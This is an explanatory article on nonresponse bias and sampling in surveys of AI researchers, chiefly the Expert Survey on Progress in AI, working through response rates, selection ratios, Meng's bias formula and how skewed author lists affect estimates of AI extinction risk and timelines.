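# Response Bias and Representativeness in Surveys of AI Researchers

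## What surveys of AI researchers ask and whom they ask

In surveys of AI researchers, people who work on artificial intelligence estimate how fast the technology will advance and how good or bad the consequences will be. Such surveys go back to at least 2009. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had published at leading AI venues. The results get wide attention, although most people invited to take part do not respond. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the first edition was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

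The figure most readers have seen is researchers' estimate of a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that one headline after another reported it in early January 2024. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* attributed it to "the leading AI scientists". The 5% is a median, the middle answer when all the responses are ranked from lowest to highest.

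Surveying a different group of people can produce a very different median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI, and their median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%. People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are an unusual group, and the paper also lists a change in the wording, the use of bands instead of free numbers, and the two years between the surveys as likely reasons for the gap between this result and ESPAI's. ESPAI's representativeness is harder to judge than that audience's, because its respondents do come from the AI research community and the doubt is about which part of it they represent.

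### The terms, followed through one invitation

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from six venues, including doctoral students who had co-written a 2022 paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

A survey's target population is the group whose views it is meant to describe, here something like "AI researchers". Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so AI Impacts used a list of people who had published papers the previous year. Such a list is called a sampling frame. It includes a student who co-wrote one of those papers but leaves out a retired pioneer of the field and an engineer who builds AI systems at a company and publishes nothing, although many people would call the engineer and the pioneer AI researchers.

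The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, 18,459 of which worked, and that 2,778 people answered at least one question. The response rate is the share of people successfully contacted who answered, here 15%. Dividing by all the addresses would give 14%. The difference is small here, but it is a reason to check the denominator before comparing the response rates of two surveys.

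Unit nonresponse occurs when an invited person does not take the survey at all, for example because they delete the email. Item nonresponse occurs when someone starts the survey but skips a question or closes the page halfway. In 2023, unit nonresponse was far more common, since about 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page.

An answer can also be missing because AI Impacts never showed the respondent the question. AI Impacts explains that it sends most questions to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. For example, one question in a survey of 2,778 people has only 655 answers because the other three quarters were not shown it, not because they refused to answer. Since respondents are assigned to questions at random, these missing answers make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

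Unit and item nonresponse can both cause nonresponse bias, which is the difference between a survey's result and the result if everyone invited had answered. Nonresponse doesn't bias the result if respondents and nonrespondents hold similar views, but it does if, say, researchers who find talk of extinction foolish also tend to delete the invitation. A low response rate leaves room for this bias but doesn't prove that it exists. A large sample doesn't protect against it, because more answers from the same kind of person reproduce the same error. The bias can also differ between questions in the same survey, since respondents might have typical views on timing but not on risk.

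### What counts as junior or senior

The student in the example is junior by any measure, but many other researchers are harder to classify because there are several measures of seniority and no agreement on which to use. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts used three: citations (with cut-offs at 100, 1,000 and 10,000), the year a person started a PhD (2018, 2013 and 2003), and years in the current field (5, 10 and 20). Job title is another common measure.

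These measures of seniority can disagree. In 2023, a physicist who began a doctorate in 1998 and moved to machine learning in 2019 was senior by PhD date but a newcomer by years in the field. The same physicist might have had thousands of citations, all to physics papers. A student who helped with one very popular paper can pass 1,000 citations before graduating. Some capable research engineers have no PhD, so their seniority can't be measured by PhD date. Job titles are also unreliable, because "research scientist" at a company can mean a recent graduate or someone with twenty years of experience.

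Anyone can look up a researcher's citations, even if the researcher ignored the survey, but researchers usually have to report how long they have worked in their current field. Comparisons of respondents with non-respondents therefore tend to use citations to measure seniority, while comparisons of opinions among respondents can use any of the measures. As a result, a finding that "seniors" answer less often and a finding that "seniors" worry less may be about different groups of people.

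### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two venues. In 2022 these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and the 2024 survey used the same six venues. The questions have stayed almost identical, so readers can track the answers over time.

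Questionnaires vary between respondents. A respondent might receive four of 39 questions about particular tasks, such as folding laundry, and one of several versions of a question on a larger topic. This keeps the survey short and also tests the effect of wording. Because respondents get versions at random, a large difference between the answers to two versions must come from the wording rather than the people.

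The main question about timing is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

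Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three pairs, which gives F_i(t), the probability that person i assigns to HLMI being feasible by year t. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

The published year is the one in which F(t), the average of the respondents' curves, reaches 50%. The 2023 survey's figure of 2047 therefore comes from averaging 1,714 curves and is not the median respondent's answer. If one group of researchers expects HLMI sooner and makes up a larger share of the sample than of the list, the average curve rises too early, in proportion to that group's excess share.

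The forecast date for HLMI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years in which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined forecast was 34 years away. A separate group estimated when all occupations, rather than all tasks, could be automated. Their combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Any effect of who answered should be compared with these differences.

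There are two kinds of question about extreme outcomes. Everyone receives the question on overall impact, which is how good or bad HLMI will be for humanity in the long run, assuming it will exist at some point. Respondents divide 100% among five categories, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and human extinction is the example given for "extremely bad". In 2023 the median for that category was 5% and the mean was 9%.

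The other kind stands alone, without categories to fill and without the assumption that HLMI arrives. Respondents give a probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There are three versions, and each person sees one:

| Version of the question | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances are the cause | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
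| Human inability to control advanced AI is the cause | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances are the cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first, yet it drew higher answers, which is a reason not to read the numbers as careful calculations. The means also differ between the two kinds of question, though both medians were 5%. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of 9% when they had to divide 100% among possible outcomes, and gave extinction or disempowerment a mean of 16.2% in the general version.

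Neither kind of question measures extinction alone, so the headlines about wiping out humanity covered only part of what respondents were asked about. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction and how much on other disasters. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

### The headline series

AI Impacts published its report on the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, about 21 months after respondents completed the questionnaire. The table's 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news article on that report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The earlier figures come from AI Impacts and from Grace and colleagues. The last column uses the general version of the extinction question.

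| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median for "extremely bad" outcome | Median for extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | – | 10% |

Portfolio reports only the extinction question for 2024, which is why the table has a dash. For the 2022 survey, it gives 2059 where Grace and colleagues give 2060. The respondent counts are also not quite comparable. The 2,778 are all those who answered at least one question, while the 1,580 are those left from 2,052 after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

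In 2016, surveyed researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years, and by 2024 the expected wait had fallen to 18 years. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts also began recruiting from six venues instead of two, but respondents from the two original venues held much the same views as the full sample.

The change in the last column looks larger than it is. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay the same for years and then jump. According to AI Impacts, so many respondents answered exactly 5% in 2023 that the answer at the 45th percentile was still 5%. Across the three versions of the question, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did so in 2024. That four-point increase moved the median from one round number to the next, which doubled it. The mean for the general version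 rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers may have become somewhat more worried, but a slightly different mix of respondents could also produce a four-point shift, and the response rate was lower in 2024, at 10%.

A median also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. Richard Hanania's newsletter gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for December 2024, so about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. This fits Portfolio's figure of 26% of respondents at 25% or higher.

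### How a sample comes to lean towards juniors

A sample can contain too many early-career people because of the list, or because of who on the list replies.

Each person on an author list receives one invitation, regardless of seniority or number of papers. A laboratory with one professor and ten publishing students therefore adds ten juniors and one senior to the list. Experienced people who no longer publish at these venues are not on it. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors believe researchers at the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

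Whether a sampling list full of students is a problem depends on the target population. The list is accurate if the survey aims to describe everyone who now publishes at the leading venues. If the survey aims to learn what people with long experience think, the list overrepresents junior researchers, and even a 100% response rate would not correct that.

Differences in who responds can skew the sample further. Senior researchers are often busier, and AI Impacts found that in 2023, authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as invited authors in general. Analysts can partly correct for this by reweighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the sampling frame. This works to the extent that senior researchers who responded have similar views to those who did not, and it cannot add the views of people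 outside the sampling frame.

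## How unequal response rates can change a result

A hypothetical survey much like ESPAI shows how far unequal response rates can distort a result. Its organisers invite 1,000 AI researchers and 150 answer, a response rate of 15%. Of those 150, 60 are worried, meaning that they see at least a 10% chance of AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey therefore reports that 40% of AI researchers are worried. The numbers are invented but realistic. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 were worried in this sense, depending on the question.

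We can't tell from the 150 answers alone how many of the 1,000 are worried. If worried researchers were as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share is 40%. If they were twice as likely, it is 25%. In that case, 60 of 250 worried researchers (24%) and 90 of 750 others (12%) answered, which gives the same 150 answers. The selection ratio is how many times as likely one group is to answer as another, here 2. For a reported share s and a selection ratio k, the true share is s / [s + k(1 − s)].

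| Selection ratio | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | True share worried | Error in the reported 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% | none |
| 1.5 | 19.5% | 13% | 31% | 9 points |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 25% | 15 points |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 18% | 22 points |

The survey could also understate the share of worried researchers. If they were half as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be 57%. Supporters and critics of ESPAI disagree about which ratio is closest to reality.

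### The formula for the bias

The table covers two groups and a yes-or-no opinion. A more general formula works for any opinion that has a number, such as a probability of extinction. Give each invited person i an opinion y_i and a chance of answering p_i. In the example, y_i is 1 for a worried researcher and 0 for anyone else. If N people receive invitations, the average opinion among respondents will be about

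(p_1 y_1 + p_2 y_2 + … + p_N y_N) / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N)

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns this into the average of p × y, divided by the average of p. The covariance of p and y, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the average of p × y minus the average of p times the average of y. Substituting one into the other gives

average among respondents = average among everyone invited + Cov(p, y) / average of p

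The last term is the nonresponse bias. With two groups, the covariance is the product of their shares and the gap between their response rates. For a selection ratio of 2, that is 0.25 × 0.75 × (0.24 − 0.12) = 0.0225. Dividing by the average response rate of 0.15 gives a bias of 0.15, which is the 15 percentage points between the true 25% and the reported 40%.

A low response rate does not bias the result if answering is unrelated to opinion, because the covariance is then zero. If they are related, the same gap in response rates causes a larger error when the average response rate is lower. A 12-point gap produces an error of 15 points when the average is 15%, but less than 4 points when it is 60%.

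A high response rate limits how wrong a survey result can be, but it does not rule out a large error. If 96% of worried researchers and 48% of the others answered, the overall response rate would be 60%, and the survey would still report that 40% were worried when the true share was 25%. With a 15% response rate and 40% of respondents worried, the true share could be anything from 6%, if none of the 850 non-respondents is worried, to 91%, if they all are. With a 60% response rate and the same 40% among respondents, the range is 24% to 64%. The extremes are implausible, but the width of the range shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about people who did not answer.

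AI Impacts uses worst-case reasoning of this kind for people who left the 2023 survey early or skipped the last extinction question. Even if they were the least concerned respondents, the median would still be 5%. This covers only item nonresponse. Applying the same reasoning to the 85% who never took part would allow almost any result.

Unequal response rates usually distort a result less when they depend on a trait related to opinion than when they depend on opinion itself. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 researchers are senior, as measured by citations, and seniors are half as likely to answer as juniors. Seniors then make up 11% of respondents instead of 20%. If the share of worried researchers is 20 percentage points lower among seniors, the survey overstates the share who are worried by less than 2 points. The same two-to-one difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers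 produced an error of 15 points. Analysts can also reduce the smaller error by reweighting by seniority, but they can't reweight by opinion because they don't know the opinions of people who didn't respond.

### Why thousands of answers do not cure selection

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard University, rewrote the bias formula to separate the quality of the data from the quantity. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces each person's chance of answering with what the person did, 1 for answering and 0 for not answering. This makes the formula exact for any particular survey:

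error = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ

Here f is the response rate, σ is the standard deviation of opinion among everyone invited, and ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion. The formula follows from the previous one because a covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of answering is √[f(1 − f)].

With a selection ratio of 2, the correlation is about 0.146, the middle term is 2.38 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so their product is again 0.15. The number of answers affects the result only through f, the fraction of people who responded. If the organisers invited 100,000 similar researchers instead of 1,000 and collected 15,000 answers, the error would still be 15 points.

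Meng also converts the correlation into an effective sample size, which is how many answers from a perfect random sample would be equally accurate. The expected squared error of a random sample of n people is about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

effective sample size ≈ f / [(1 − f) × ρ²]

Meng illustrates this with a correlation of 0.05, which another statistician had described as "extremely modest" in a similar context. With a response rate of 15%, the formula gives 0.15 / (0.85 × 0.0025), or about 71. If the correlation in the 2023 survey was 0.05, its 2,778 answers gave an estimate about as accurate as 71 answers from a perfect random sample would.

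In the running example, a correlation of 0.05 means that about 17.5% of worried researchers and 13.7% of the others answered. This gap would be easy to miss, but it would mean that the true share of worried researchers is 34% instead of 40%. A selection ratio of 2 would reduce the effective sample size to about 8.

The figure of 71 is an illustration, because it depends on a correlation that nobody has measured for ESPAI. Even 71 random answers would usually estimate the share of worried researchers to within about 11 percentage points. That is imprecise for such a large survey, but it is enough to refute a claim that hardly any AI researchers are worried.

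Ordinary margins of error don't account for this problem. For a random sample of 2,778 people of whom 40% are worried, the usual 95% interval runs from about 38% to 42%. If the selection ratio is 2, the true figure is 25%, far outside that interval. Collecting more answers in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) attributes it to error bars that cover only sampling error, the chance variation in who gets sampled, when they should cover the total error.

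In a large study of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found a correlation of only about −0.005 between responding and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the pot is well stirred. Increasing the sample size doesn't help much when people's answers are related to whether they respond.

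Meng could calculate the correlation between answering and opinion because the election showed the true vote. This correlation can't be calculated from a sample alone, because everyone in the sample answered. No later event will show what all the researchers invited in 2023 thought, so estimates of the bias in ESPAI have to use other evidence. The formula also assumes the recorded answers are accurate, so it doesn't cover errors that arise when respondents misunderstand a question or when its wording changes their answer.

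### Why a median can stay put while worry changes

The same selection can affect a share, a mean and a median very differently. In the running example, suppose the worried respondents give extinction an average probability of 36% and the others an average of 3%. The mean among respondents is then 16.2%, which happens to match the mean for the general extinction question in 2023. The mean among everyone invited would be about 11% with a selection ratio of 2, and 9% with a ratio of 3.

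Unequal response rates can leave the median unchanged. Suppose 35% of respondents answer below 5%, 25% answer exactly 5%, and 40%, the worried researchers, answer 10% or more. When the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, those of exactly 5% run from the 35th percentile to the 60th, so the median is 5%. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the answers of exactly 5% would run from the 44th percentile to the 75th among everyone invited. If they were three times as likely, the range would be the 48th to the 82nd. The median would still be 5% in both cases, although the share of worried researchers would fall from 40% of respondents to 25% or 18% of everyone invited. The median among everyone invited would be below 5% only if worried researchers were more than four times as likely to respond.

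This protection is weaker if the chance of responding rises gradually with concern. Suppose researchers whose estimate is 10% or more are three times as likely to respond as those whose estimate is below 5%, and researchers whose estimate is exactly 5% are twice as likely. About 58% of everyone invited would then have an estimate below 5%, so the median would also be below 5%.

An unchanged median of 5% is therefore compatible with a wide range of selection ratios. It is better evidence about the typical researcher than about how many researchers are seriously worried. When answers cluster at a few values, the median can stay the same under small shifts in the sample, but it can also jump, as it did between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. The published date for HLMI comes from an average, so clustering does not keep it fixed in the same way.

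### Does a higher response rate mean less bias?

Survey researchers have tested whether response rates predict bias, using surveys for which they know something about the people who did not answer, for instance from official records. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva published the best-known collection of these tests in 2008. *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (Wagner, 2017) reports that they analysed 959 estimates from 59 surveys with varying response rates and found very little correlation between the response rate and the bias. *Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) cites a 2006 review by Groves among the evidence that nonresponse rates are poor indicators of nonresponse error.

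The bias formula helps to explain this finding, because questions in the same survey can share a response rate but differ in the covariance between answering and opinion.

Response rates still matter, however. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the same collection. They combined the errors within each survey into a single score and found that overall bias varied between surveys, as well as between questions, which Groves and Peytcheva had emphasised. They also argue from theory that raising the response rate can reduce bias on average across a survey's estimates. Wagner notes that their results depended somewhat on how they built the score.

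Even if higher response rates reduce bias on average, they may not reduce it in a particular survey. As the National Academies point out in a review of nonresponse, organisers could remove bias with more money and effort if it had a simple linear relationship with response rates, but the evidence does not show one. The effect depends largely on who the extra effort brings in. Suppose reminders persuade another 50 of the 1,000 researchers to answer, which raises the response rate from 15% to 20%. If 5 of the 50 are worried, the reported share falls from 40% to 32.5%, closer to the true 25%. If 35 are worried, it rises to 47.5%, and the survey becomes less accurate.

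Groves and Peytcheva found only a weak relationship between response rates and bias, so ESPAI's response rate alone gives critics little reason to dismiss it. The finding also gives defenders little reassurance, because it doesn't show how biased any one survey is. Their collection also depends on quantities that researchers could check, whereas no official record contains AI researchers' opinions about extinction.

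### The 60% rule and the defence of 15%

Some medical journals ask for a response rate of at least 60% to publish a survey, and critics have used this standard against ESPAI. Yet many surveys in medical journals have fallen short of it. In *Response Rates to Mail Surveys Published in Medical Journals*, Asch and colleagues found that published surveys of physicians had a mean response rate of 54%, compared with 68% for surveys of non-physicians. They call the response rate "at best an indirect indication" of bias, and advise editors and readers to pay more attention to assessments of bias and less to specific thresholds.

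AI Impacts replies that 15% is typical or even high for a survey like ESPAI. It relies mainly on a 2003 paper by Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys. Larger invitation lists tended to have lower response rates, and the expected rate was around 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Specialised populations such as scientists also tended to respond less often. AI Impacts also cites a survey reported in 2025 by O'Donovan and colleagues, who recruited AI researchers in a similar way and got a 4% response rate.

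Hamilton's paper is a weak foundation for a general standard. It is more than twenty years old and appears to come from a survey company rather than an academic journal. Typical response rates also depend on whom organisers contact and how. Daikeler, Bošnjak and Lozar Manfreda (2020), in *Web Versus Other Survey Modes*, revisited a 2008 analysis of 45 experiments in which web surveys had response rates 11 percentage points lower than other surveys. They thought internet use had changed enough since then to justify repeating the analysis. Anseel, Lievens and colleagues (2010), in *Response Rates in Organizational Science, 1995–2008*, analysed 2,037 surveys and compared response rates across groups of respondents, with separate expected ranges for different survey methods. A mail survey of doctors and a mixed collection of online surveys from 2003 are therefore both poor benchmarks for an emailed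 survey of AI researchers around the world.

Even a perfect benchmark would only show whether AI Impacts recruited as well as other organisers do. It wouldn't show whether the people who answered were more worried than those who did not, and a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. The 60% rule is relevant to bias because a higher response rate lowers the maximum selection ratio. If 40% of respondents are worried and the response rate is 60%, worried researchers can be at most 2.1 times as likely to answer as the others. At a 15% response rate, they could be up to 10 times as likely. A ratio near 10 is hard to believe, since nearly every worried researcher on the list would have had to answer, but we can't tell from the response rate alone whether the ratio is 1 or is 2 or 3.

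## Who is invited and who answers

AI Impacts knows the name of everyone it invited, so it can look up the people who did not respond and compare them with those who did. The comparison has to start from the invitation list, because a list of authors includes many early-career researchers regardless of who responds.

### Why author lists are young

ESPAI's respondents are fairly new to their subjects. Grace and colleagues asked them which area of AI they had worked in for longest, and the median time in that area was 5 years among those who answered. Their total experience in AI could be longer, since someone who spent six years on computer vision and then five on language models would report only the six.

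Growth alone can produce a figure like this. If a field doubles in size every five years and nobody leaves, half of its members joined within the last five years. A fast-growing field therefore has many newcomers on its author list even if its senior members answer every survey.

ESPAI also lists each researcher once, however many papers they published. A professor who publishes ten papers in a year, each with a different student, is one of 11 people on the list but supplies ten of the 20 names on the papers. Counting people is sensible for a survey of opinion, since nobody should get ten votes for ten papers, but it gives little weight to the people who direct the research.

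AI Impacts invites people who published in a single year, which makes its list slightly less dominated by students than a list of everyone who has published at these venues recently. Suppose a professor publishes every year for five years, and five students publish once each, in different years. A list for any one year would include the professor and one student, while a list covering all five years would include the professor and all five students.

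Grace and colleagues do not report what share of the invited authors were students, recent graduates or professors, so we can't say exactly how much of the sample's youth comes from the invitation list. We can estimate it roughly by assuming that researchers with more than five years in their area were two thirds as likely to answer as newer ones, which is close to the gap AI Impacts found for highly cited authors. If each group made up half of the respondents, newer researchers would be 40% of the list. Unequal response would have raised their share to 50%, and the list would account for the rest of the sample's youth.

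The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. It drew up its list of invitees from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and asked people to confirm that their work related to AI before they began the survey. It did not weight the answers because no definitive source describes the population of AI experts.

### The 2023 invitations, step by step

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's publications at its six venues. It found email addresses for 92% of them by searching those papers, other AI publications and other sources. In early October it announced the survey to all these addresses. After a small trial of payments, it offered everyone $50 or an equivalent reward. It sent most of the invitations on 15 October, then four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October.

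| Stage | People | Share of names |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | 100% |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 85% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 13% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 12% |

The published response rate is 15%, but it falls to 13% when everyone on the original list is counted. The difference comes from roughly 3,300 authors whom AI Impacts could not reach because it found no address or the email bounced (1,607 cases). These authors may differ from those it reached. For example, universities often close student accounts after graduation, so recent graduates could be over-represented among the bounces. That would make the sample slightly less junior than the list, but Grace and colleagues do not describe the people they failed to reach.

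Some invitations sent to working addresses probably also went unread because they landed in spam folders or abandoned accounts. The response rate among people who saw an invitation could therefore be higher than 15%, but these figures aren't enough to calculate it.

About 82% of the people with working addresses never opened the survey, and another 492 opened it but answered nothing. Most of the selection therefore happened before people saw any questions, when they could judge the survey only from the emails and what they already knew about it. If opinions about AI influenced who took part, they must have done so mainly at that stage.

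The short response window may also have affected who answered. Most people invited in 2023 had nine days to respond, whereas the 2022 survey was open for more than seven weeks, from 12 June to 3 August. People who are travelling or have a deadline are more likely to miss a short window. This could be one reason why senior researchers answered less often in 2023, but AI Impacts did not test it.

### Response rates from 2016 to 2024

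The four ESPAI rounds and a closely related 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues used different invitation lists. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts and its FAQ, the 2024 figures from Portfolio, and the rest from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | People invited | Number invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two venues | – | 352 | "somewhat higher" than in 2023 |
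| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2018 authors at NeurIPS or ICML | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS or ICML | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2023 authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The number invited in 2022 is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 738 responses by the 17% response rate. AI Impacts contacted only half of the authors that year because it split the addresses evenly with another survey. It chose its half at random, so the sample was smaller but no less representative.

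The response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023, but the share of people contacted who finished the survey rose from about 12% to about 14%. In 2022, 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished, compared with 95% in 2023. Because of these early departures, fewer people answered some questions. In 2022, 559 people, about three quarters of respondents, answered the question on the overall impact of HLMI, compared with 97% in 2023. The 2022 results on extreme outcomes are therefore more affected by item nonresponse than the 2023 results, despite the higher response rate in 2022.

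The 2024 response rate of 10% is a share of all the addresses, including any that did not work. On the same basis, the 2023 rate was 14%, so the rate fell by about four percentage points, not five. AI Impacts later removed 472 respondents, 23% of the total, because it had invited them by mistake. If the same share of the 19,874 addresses belonged to people invited by mistake, the response rate among the intended group was still about 10%. It was somewhat lower if those people were more willing to answer than the others, and somewhat higher if they were less willing.

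The 2024 invitation list was about as long as the 2023 list, so a longer list can't explain this drop. Some researchers may have tired of the survey, since anyone who published at these venues in both 2022 and 2023 could have received two invitations in 14 months. Those who had already taken it may have seen little reason to take it again.

A falling response rate can make opinion appear to change when it has not. Suppose 40% of everyone invited is worried about extinction, and the response rate among worried researchers is three percentage points higher than among the others. If the overall response rate is 15%, about 45% of respondents will be worried. If the overall rate falls to 10% and the gap stays at three points, about 47% will be. That two-point increase is about half of the four-point rise between 2023 and 2024 in the share of respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at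 least a 10% chance. The increase depends on the gap staying the same size, because if both groups' response rates fell in proportion, the share would stay at 45%.

The four venues added in 2023 can explain only a small part of the change in forecasts since 2022. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had published only at the added venues. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups' forecasts differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for the automation of all occupations. Between 2022 and 2023, the same two forecasts moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, respectively.

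### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

To see who was missing from its 2023 survey, AI Impacts drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. It used public data to make a best guess at each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Using public data for both samples was a good choice, because taking respondents' details from the questionnaire instead might have created some of the differences between the samples.

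Grace and colleagues report the results using two statistics that are easy to confuse. For industry and gender, they compare a group's share of respondents with its share of non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. For citations and region, they compare a group's response rate with the overall rate. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as invited authors overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

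The second pair is simple to convert into response rates. With an overall rate of 15%, highly cited authors answered at a rate of 0.69 × 15%, or about 10%, and people in Asia at about 13%. The figures for industry and women take another step. Suppose AI Impacts reaches 1,000 authors, of whom 150 answer and 850 do not, and 25% of the non-respondents work in industry. That makes about 212 non-respondents from industry. The industry share of respondents is 0.61 × 25%, or about 15%, which makes 23 people. So 23 of 235 industry researchers answered, a response rate of about 10%. The assumed 25% makes no difference to the result. If r is the overall response rate and R is the ratio of the two shares, then

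response rate of the group = rR / (1 − r + rR)

| Group | Reported figure | What it compares | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | Share of respondents with share of non-respondents | 9.7% |
| Women | 66% | Share of respondents with share of non-respondents | 10.4% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | Group's response rate with overall rate | 10.4% |
| People in Asia | 84% | Group's response rate with overall rate | 12.6% |
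| Everyone | – | – | 15% |

AI Impacts describes two of these results differently in its later FAQ. It reports that women took part at about 66% of the base rate, which would put their response rate at 9.9% instead of 10.4%, a difference too small to matter. The second difference could matter more, because AI Impacts applies the 84% to people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia instead of people in Asia, a group that would include a researcher who studied in Beijing and now works in California.

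The samples are also small enough that some of the ratios are uncertain. Women were only around one in ten of either sample. If they made up 10% of non-respondents and 6.6% of respondents, the figure of 66% is based on about 59 women who did not answer and 24 who did. A 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 42% to 104%, so women may have been just as likely to answer as men. The industry result is more certain. If a quarter of non-respondents worked in industry, the interval would run from about 46% to 81%.

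Three of the four groups in the table answered at about two thirds of the overall rate, so Grace and colleagues are being generous when they conclude that most groups responded at similar rates. But even a gap of this size has a limited effect on the results. In the earlier example, where seniors were half as likely to answer as juniors, the survey overstated worry by less than 2 points. With the measured 69% in place of one half, and the same assumptions otherwise, the error would be about 1.2 points.

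The four ratios do not show how the characteristics combine. Many people in industry may also be highly cited, in which case the two low response rates partly describe the same people. If the two effects were independent, a highly cited researcher in industry would have a response rate of about 7%, less than half the average. Grace and colleagues also looked up when people started their PhDs but do not report response rates by start year. The finding that senior researchers answered less often in 2023 is therefore based on citations, which depend on subject and luck as well as years of work.

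Industry researchers are less likely to be on the invitation list, and those invited are less likely to answer. Suppose a company and a university each have 100 AI researchers, and 20 at the company and 80 at the university published at the six venues last year. The survey would invite four times as many people from the university. With response rates of about 10% in industry and 16% in academia, it would receive 2 answers from the company and 13 from the university. Weighting by response rate can correct for the difference in response rates, but not for the larger difference in invitations, so the likely shortage of frontier-company staff in the 2024 sample is hard to repair.

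### What career records leave out

Public records describe researchers' careers but rarely their opinions about human extinction. If worry were equally common among women and men, in industry and academia, and at every citation level, respondents would match non-respondents on all these characteristics even if worried researchers were twice as likely to answer. The 15-point error in the earlier example could therefore occur even with a perfect match.

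Comparing the opinions of highly cited and less cited respondents does not fully solve this problem, because highly cited people who answered may not think like those who did not. A professor with 5,000 citations who spends fifteen minutes on a survey about the future of AI may be more interested in the subject than an equally cited colleague who deletes the invitation.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link where they could quickly explain why. Only 12 did so, out of a list of almost 20,000 addresses. Their reasons are also hard to interpret. AI Impacts points out that someone who says they have no time might have found the time if they had been more concerned about AI.

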